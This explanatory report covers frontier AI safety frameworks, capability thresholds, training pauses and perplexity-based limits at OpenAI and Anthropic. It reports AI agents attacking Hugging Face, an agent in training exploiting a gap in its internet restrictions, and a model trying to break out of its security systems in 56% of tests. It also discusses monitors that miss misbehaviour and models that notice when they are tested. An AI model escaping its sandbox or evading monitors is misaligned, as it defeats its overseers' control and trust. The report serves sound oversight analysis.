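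The new safeguards included classifiers, separate AI programs that check prompts and answers and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. Anthropic also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and staff might notice. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions, and said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing the safeguards before any model required them, which greatly shortened its response time.

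In February 2026, Anthropic still could not argue strongly that the risk was either low or high, because its newer models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the safeguards that it first introduced provisionally.

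OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" for biological and chemical risk. The system's documentation said OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the company's definition of "High". OpenAI applied the corresponding safeguards as a precaution and released the product.

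By late 2025 OpenAI was preparing to do the same for cybersecurity. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience* announced that the company was planning as though each new model could reach "High", which it defined as the ability to develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. In February 2026 OpenAI applied the rating to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, again without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

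A company that plans as though every new model might have reached a dangerous capability level gets less use from its tests for that level. The safeguards stay in place when results are inconclusive, and each new model is likely to be harder to clear than the last. This is tolerable while the safeguards impose little burden, but the company still has to rule out the next capability level, where the safeguards are much more burdensome.

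### GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

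OpenAI had expert opinions and a few days of test results, and announced its conclusion the day after reaching it. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training. If it had waited for a positive finding, its framework would not have required these measures until September 1, 25 days later.

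By then OpenAI had better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently (*Path to Astra*, 2026). During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also produced an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level.

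OpenAI resolved its uncertainty in under four weeks, while Anthropic's uncertainty about biology has lasted more than a year. This is probably partly because they can collect different kinds of evidence. Testers can attack a copy of a browser without hurting anyone, and a working attack demonstrates the ability. Nobody can safely demonstrate the equivalent with a biological weapon.

OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating. The rating shifted the focus from what the model could do to whether the safeguards would hold. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests made with techniques for evading safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added classifiers and monitoring because refusals alone would not be enough. It also gave both models tasks that offered a chance to break into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of these tests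 and Astra in none, though OpenAI ran the tests itself under artificial conditions.

OpenAI planned to make Astra broadly available but at first limit its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the safeguards might interrupt other users' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

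### The training pauses

Restrictions on release do not prevent a model from causing harm during training or testing. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It let individual projects resume once it had secured them.

On August 18 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. During the pause it strengthened its research systems, tested them for weaknesses by staging its own attacks, and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour and the safeguards. It restarted the largest run on August 28, after putting new safety and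 security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

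The new monitoring system applies the "cannot rule out" rule on a much smaller scale. When it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to prove the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers.

Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The pause followed two incidents made public in late July.

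OpenAI stopped again in September, this time suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* links this to several security breaches, including one in which an agent in training exploited a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot. The Associated Press reported at the time that OpenAI would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. At the end of November, Webtekno still did not know whether the pause had ended. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, said the pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that they gave it as an example of how hard it is to hold back without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards.

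In the most recent delay, at the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the start of its next model's early training from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the training delay as proactive and not a response to a particular risk. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company would use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and better protect model weights. The company would also wait 14 days before using any newly trained model to research future ones.

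Incidents prompted most of these pauses, although the early results for Astra contributed to the August ones. The conditions for ending the pauses were mostly about the company's own controls. They are therefore less likely to last indefinitely than a strict precautionary ban, because a company can check whether it has isolated its research systems even if it cannot establish what its models can do. But OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met its conditions, and "confident" is a loose standard for resuming after the September breaches. Anthropic's training delay is easier for outsiders to check because it ends on a date, although six weeks may not be enough.

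### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026, before any of these pauses, Anthropic withdrew a promise that could have required it to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the earlier policy as including a commitment to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

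Anthropic's own commitments can differ greatly from its recommendations for the industry. One threshold concerns AI that could help well-supported experts create weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. For such a model, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal the model or reliably defeat its safeguards.

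Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous test results made its public case weak. American politics had also turned against regulation. In addition, a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

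Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model. It must then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument for their own models. It must then wait until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

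This reverses the role of uncertainty. The old rule required stronger safeguards when Anthropic did not know enough about its own model, whereas the new one imposes no duty to delay when Anthropic does not know enough about its competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. This will probably be the usual case, because competitors keep their progress secret.

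Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has largely replaced firm barriers to release with arguments that it finds reasonable itself, and that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Karnofsky, who made the case for if-then commitments and now works at Anthropic, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have believed the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly told them so more than a dozen times.

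Anthropic's argument about competition has some force, but any company in a close race could make it, just as any could use the escape clause that Karnofsky suggested. Events after February also complicate the argument, because both Anthropic and OpenAI paused work at considerable cost and neither stopped doing safety research. Those pauses were short, so they are little evidence of what a year-long one would do.

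Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it did so in August and November. A voluntary pause reduces risk as much as a promised one of the same length, but competitors deciding whether to slow down and governments deciding whether to regulate can no longer count on Anthropic to stop under stated conditions.

### Thresholds for self-improvement

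A company can rule out a capability only if it has said clearly what would count as a model having it. OpenAI's framework places a model at the Critical level for self-improvement if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it can produce an improvement as large as a new generation of models in one fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

Critics object that neither condition has a workable measure. OpenAI doesn't specify a test for a superhuman research scientist, a way to compare one generation of improvement with another, or how many months the acceleration must last. Even the better-studied trends are hard to measure. Epoch AI's estimate of how long better methods take to halve the computing power needed for early training has a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. With that much uncertainty, a fivefold acceleration might take a long time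 to detect.

The second condition may also apply too late. If "several months" means six, a model would have to produce 30 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before OpenAI had to halt. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without similar safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and judge that overall risk has not meaningfully increased.

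One proposed replacement is to halt when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, with the decision made by an independent body. This threshold is much clearer, but two working months are about 320 hours, far beyond what METR could reliably measure for most of 2026. Regulators would need either far longer tests or a much lower trigger.

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it liked. It therefore published a report on how the model might sabotage the company's work. It had already promised such a report for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This commitment is useful when a threshold is ambiguous, because comparing a model with an earlier one is easier than judging whether it has crossed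 the threshold.

Anthropic's newer threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, has also needed clarification. In April the company said this meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend might continue. That reasoning has some merit, but under this rule AI could do most of the work of improving AI without crossing a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement.

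### What the law requires

A company can rewrite its own framework, as Anthropic did. Laws are harder to change, but under most of them, uncertainty about a capability is not a reason for stronger safeguards.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models, which the Act identifies partly by a threshold for training compute. Companies that sign it must look for serious risks beyond the four kinds it names and run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. They must also forecast when their models will exceed the highest risk level any of them has reached.

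Signatories then have to decide whether each risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in their tests and for abilities a model may gain later. If a risk is unacceptable, they must not go ahead as planned. A company with less reason to trust its tests needs a wider margin, so uncertainty alone can trigger a duty. This partly answers Amodio's complaint that European rules rest on the assumption that regulators can know the risks. But companies choose their own risk levels and margins, and a margin around a named risk does not cover an ability nobody has imagined. The Commission has had power to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026.

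California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires transparency. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", so a capability that nobody has foreseen falls outside the assessment. The law does not itself require a company to add safeguards after an inconclusive test, but if the company's framework promises them whenever it cannot rule out a capability, the company must keep that promise. The company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

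Anthropic meets such legal requirements through documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so California might not be able to enforce a promise in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows a similar approach. It will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Uncertainty about a capability does not by itself trigger additional safeguards under this law either. According to Lawfare, both states apply certain provisions only to developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more, so a smaller company would be exempt from those provisions even if its model's capabilities were just as uncertain.

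The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it would impose no legal duty even if a dangerous capability were confirmed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants American legislation to go further, with required testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people. The risk assessments he proposes would also cover models that companies use only internally. He opposes stopping AI development, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable, and believes careful developers can make the risks very small.

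Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that good practice and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. This doubt bears on the "cannot rule out" rule because a company that applies safeguards when it cannot measure a capability is also assuming that they would withstand the capability if the model had it. OpenAI could test that assumption for Astra by attacking its own defences with the model's known skills. A company has much less to test against when nobody can measure the model's skills.

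## Limits tied to a stand-in measure: training compute and perplexity

When nobody can measure a dangerous ability, lawmakers or companies can limit a proxy measure, which is something measurable that tends to change with it. Speed limits work this way, because police can measure speed more easily than dangerous driving and the two usually go together. For AI, the main candidates are training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) and perplexity (a measure of how well the model predicts text).

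Such a limit can cover capabilities that nobody has thought of, whereas an if-then commitment requires somebody to name the capability first. But the limit only works while the capability rises with the proxy, and nobody can directly check that for an unmeasured capability.

### Training compute

Developers count training compute in floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. For a typical language model, a rough estimate is

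$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of tokens, or words and pieces of words, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The developer chooses both numbers, so it knows before training starts whether it will cross a limit. An inspector can make an independent estimate from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

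These advantages help explain why MIRI's proposed treaty limits compute. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) made a similar proposal three years earlier. It called for an international authority, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, to inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It also suggested that developers might agree to cap how fast the most advanced AI improves each year.

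The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to decide which general-purpose models are subject to its strictest rules. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer can continue past that point but must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

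A developer can contest the presumption. Under Article 52, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and it may attach arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the stricter rules apply. The burden of proof falls on the developer, which will find the presumption hard to rebut if it cannot measure its model's most dangerous abilities. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on evidence such as its benchmark scores and number of users. It can revise the threshold as technology changes.

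A fixed compute threshold gets looser over time because developers learn to do more with the same compute. Epoch AI estimates that better methods halve the compute needed every 4.5 to 14.3 months. At those rates, a model that needs 10<sup>25</sup> operations today would need between 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> and 3.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. A developer could then build an equally capable model without coming near the threshold.

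Compute is also a poor way to rank recent models. Earlier GPT models each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Epoch AI estimates that it instead used less compute than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Researchers had also found cheaper ways to improve performance. Many newer models, for example, write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes computing power when people use the model and so doesn't count towards a training threshold.

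Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to the old trend, so the reversal doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. But a regulator who knew only how much compute each model had used would have thought GPT-4.5 the more dangerous of the two.

### What perplexity measures

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety limits partly on it. A more efficient training method lowers a model's perplexity even if the compute stays the same, so perplexity captures progress that a compute threshold misses.

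To calculate perplexity, testers give the model text that it did not see in training. At each token, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next, and the testers record the probability *P* it gave to the token that actually came. For a text of *n* tokens, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

and the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = e^{L}$$

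Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1. Its loss is about 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, which means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI published the loss, which it also calls log-perplexity. Converting it to perplexity depends on the base of the logarithm. Machine-learning software normally uses the natural logarithm, as in the formula above, but the table also gives the values for base 2.

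| Stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity (natural log) | Typical probability given to the right token | Perplexity if base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: fluent conversation | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | 1.99 |
| GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | 1.88 |
| A later model: open mathematics problems solved | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | 1.69 |
| Expected: new abilities, not yet known | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | 1.60 to 1.62 |

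The probabilities are geometric means, calculated assuming the natural logarithm. The scores cover a narrow range, partly because the test text is computer code, much of which is easy to predict. From GPT-3.5 to the model that solved open mathematics problems, the typical probability given to the right token rose by only about ten percentage points. A perplexity of 2 has no special significance, although it falls within the range in which Pachocki expects new abilities.

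### Pachocki's argument

Pachocki says that a company developing AI first builds a large computer, then uses it to pretrain a model, and then draws out the model's abilities through prompts and further training. He thinks the surprising abilities originate mostly in pretraining. Perplexity measures progress in pretraining, and it stays useful longer than most benchmarks, since the tests people used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely too easy by the time of GPT-4.

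Pachocki's most striking example is mathematics. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. After it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki expects more abilities like this at log-perplexities between 0.68 and 0.70, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

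Pachocki also expects the loss to fall faster. AI has already helped design OpenAI's latest models, and he thinks AI-driven research could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, though the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. Pachocki expects AI to help with safety research too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

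He therefore proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The promise would name a specific advance, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* quotes his call for an industry standard that sets a "first limit on development" and explains what developers must achieve before going further, with more limits to follow.

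The rule resembles an if-then commitment, but it doesn't require anyone to detect a dangerous capability. A developer monitors the loss during training and stops when it falls to the agreed value. The developer can't fix the final loss exactly in advance, as it can with compute, but it can check the loss repeatedly during training.

### Does lower perplexity mean more danger?

Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known in advance that particular abilities would appear at particular scores. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was blunter, writing that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would fall where on OpenAI's scale (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

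This means nobody can set the limit by first working out where the danger begins, but it can still be an argument for having a limit. If each new range of scores has brought abilities that nobody foresaw, developers could agree to stop at the edge of the range they have already studied. They would only need to believe that lower scores are likely to bring more surprises.

The evidence for that belief is weak. The scores come from the models of one company, OpenAI, whose training data and methods also improved over the same years. The mathematics example is more informative than the general trend because OpenAI had been posing open problems to earlier models, and results came after it switched to a better one. But the new model may also have differed in other ways that mattered.

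Abilities also rose during a long period in which the loss fell little. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. At METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, the leading models' time horizon would have grown about 200-fold in two and three-quarter years. Mowshowitz concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in this period came almost entirely from reasoning models and other improvements after pretraining. OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

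A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would therefore have done little to slow some of the most important progress of the past few years. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity. He could reply that this reasoning only drew out abilities GPT-4 already had from pretraining. That may be so, in which case perplexity indicates what developers might eventually get a model to do, though they may take years to learn how. A perplexity limit would allow more capable models as elicitation improved, much as a compute limit does when training becomes more efficient. Regulators would have to tighten it from time to time or combine it with tests of the finished model.

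OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would help with abilities those evaluations can detect. Developers would still rely on perplexity for abilities nobody has thought of.

Developers might also look for ways around the limit. A company could stop pretraining just above the agreed score and spend the rest of its compute on reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's abilities without improving its score. It could also leave out training data that resembles the test, so that the model scores worse but stays almost as capable in other areas.

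Even a limit that nobody evaded could delay useful abilities along with dangerous ones. The mathematical and cyber abilities that Pachocki describes appeared in the same range of scores, so a limit above that range would have postponed both. Any precaution can delay large benefits, but a proxy can make this problem worse because it doesn't distinguish between useful and dangerous abilities.

### Problems with the measurement

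OpenAI calculated its scores on a sample of its internal code that it had kept out of the training data. Using the same sample each time lets the company compare old and new models. But the sample is small, as OpenAI admits, and outsiders cannot repeat the test.

The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. It could happen, for example, if the training data for later models included code that closely resembled the test sample, because their scores would then improve more on this sample than on other text. Testing the models on a second set of code from a different organisation would help to show whether this had happened.

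The way a developer divides text into tokens can also change the score. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900 summed over all its tokens. If one model's tokeniser, the program that divides the text, splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.90 per token. If the other uses 800 longer tokens, its loss is 1.125 per token. OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published scores may not correct for this. If the new tokeniser produced fewer tokens from the same code, the uncorrected scores would make the later models look worse than they were, and the flat part of the curve might hide some real progress.

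Differences between companies are harder to correct. Companies use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so one that trains more heavily on code would probably do better on a test made of code. Pachocki believes companies could find comparable measures if they were more open with one another. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the text, instead of the number of tokens, removes the effect of the tokeniser but not of the training data. Mowshowitz would be content at first with scores that are comparable only within a model family, because these would still show how fast each company is progressing.

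Another difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Even an ideal predictor would sometimes be surprised, for instance by the name a programmer chose for a variable. The loss is the sum of this unavoidable part, *H*, and the model's own shortfall, *S*:

$$L = H + S$$

Suppose a model's published score, its loss, falls from 0.76 to 0.70. If the unavoidable part of the loss is 0.30, the avoidable part falls from 0.46 to 0.40, or by 13%. If the unavoidable part is 0.60, the avoidable part falls from 0.16 to 0.10, or by 38%. The same change in the score could therefore be a modest improvement or a large one. In a list of caveats that Mint's *Explained* reproduces, Pachocki says that smaller gains in the score will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum. Limits at equal intervals, such as 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, could therefore allow a larger jump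 in ability at each step.

### How other companies and METR staff responded

METR staff gave the proposal qualified support. Ajeya Cotra thought perplexity was a natural measure for many schemes to control the pace of AI and hoped other companies would publish their scores. Mowshowitz also quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, who was unsure perplexity was exactly the right measure. Tenobrus still preferred it to compute alone, because more efficient use of compute appears to account for much of the recent acceleration in AI research.

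Neither Pachocki's post about his proposal nor TechCrunch's report on it mentioned another developer that had agreed to it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers, who say that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief, who says that different companies' scores are not directly comparable.

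*OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, in Diario TI, reports that Anthropic's Amodei welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common one. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to publish its own scores or explain why it considers the measure poor. Anthropic has said that it prefers tests of capabilities, but Mowshowitz objects that it has not proposed a specific alternative. He quotes Nathan Calvin, who suspects that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic already contains equivalent scores but says he has no inside information.

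Publishing its scores does put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because competitors can see from them how its pretraining is going. If others publish nothing, OpenAI accepts that disadvantage without gaining a shared measure.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On November 30, eight days after Pachocki's proposal, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which uses perplexity more ambitiously. They propose limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that wanted exactly what people wanted it to, if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people's abilities grow.

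They also propose that developers show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, they would focus on monitorability, or how well people can observe and check what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as their capabilities have grown. They call perplexity their closest approximation of "model IQ".

That comparison with IQ doesn't work well for a limit set relative to human ability. An IQ score places a person within a human population, while a perplexity score only shows how well a model predicted a particular set of tokens. Testers could ask people to predict the same tokens, but people rarely practise this and aren't good at it, so a machine that beat them wouldn't necessarily be more intelligent overall. OpenAI's scores can show that one of its models is probably more capable than another, but not how far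 either is above or below people.

In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot. He expects that, in the near term, monitorability and alignment will hold back progress more than any decision about how intelligent AI should be.

Making progress depend on monitoring also creates a measurement problem. To pass the first threshold, a developer has to show that its monitors would detect misbehaviour by a model. If a monitor reports nothing, the model may be behaving well or the monitor may be missing misbehaviour. Pachocki expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable, and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested or trained. A developer could therefore reach the agreed limit without a reliable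 way to show that it had met the condition for continuing.

### Amodei's proposals for pacing

Amodei proposes controlling the pace of AI mainly through inspection and law. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, sets out three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic governments and industry would work together to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Amodei reports that Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. Altman agreed in September on the need to "pace the frontier" and supported independent evaluation, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

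Amodei's second essay, published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, outlines a law based on these steps. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes its provisions. The required risk assessments would begin when a company starts training a new frontier model. The authorities could block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk to society. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed. A company that followed the rules could still be liable for harm caused by its negligence.

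The speed limit in this outline would make a company wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Time is an even simpler proxy than compute, and the wait would give human researchers a chance to study a model before it helps build its successor.

If a company produces a new generation of models every four months and needs each model's help from the start to build the next, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to about seven months. In practice, the delay would probably be shorter because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait. The wait slows development but doesn't limit how capable the models eventually become.

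Amodei's law would still need a measure of capability to decide which models are "much more capable" and therefore subject to the wait. The law would also let authorities block models that reached certain capability levels without matching safety and security, so they would need to know when a model had reached one. Perplexity could help with the waiting period, since a large drop is a reasonable sign that a new model differs substantially from the last. It would be less useful for a rule about biological weapons, because it doesn't show how much biological knowledge the model contains.

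### The missing number, verifier and enforcer

Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date for agreeing on one. A log-perplexity of 0.70 is an obvious candidate, because he expects unknown abilities to begin appearing at that level. But the figure applies only to OpenAI's test code and way of counting tokens, so other companies could not adopt it directly. Developers would first have to agree on a common test and then find the equivalent score.

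They would also need someone to check the results, and OpenAI has not named anyone to do this. A neutral body could keep a secret collection of text and code, run each company's models on it under secure conditions, and publish the loss per character. It would have to replace the collection occasionally, in case the text ended up in training data, and retest older models to keep the scores comparable. Embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes could confirm that each company had submitted its most advanced model.

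Anthropic's delay of its next training run shows why outside checks matter. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is sufficient. The critic accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because the company mentioned the delay in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. A shared perplexity limit would have the same weakness if each company tested its own models and reported its own compliance.

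Finally, somebody has to be able to stop a company that crosses the limit. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's November proposals rely on agreement among developers and give governments no specific role. The proposals also specify no consequences for a developer that breaks the agreement. They are weaker than OpenAI's 2023 proposal, which included an authority with powers to inspect and restrict. Amodei's proposed law would let authorities block training, but Congress has not passed it.

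Even an American law would not bind developers elsewhere. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story on WPXI, reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If American developers stopped at an agreed limit and Chinese developers continued at their current pace, Chinese models would probably reach that limit within a year.

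## Whether new capabilities can be forecast

Monitoring works only if trends give some warning of new capabilities. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity scores, but some other forecasts have been much more accurate. Accuracy depends heavily on whether people are predicting the overall level of AI ability, the score on a particular test, or the arrival of an ability that nobody has named.

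### The overall level of ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale with no maximum, which lets people compare models released years apart even after the older tests become too easy. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

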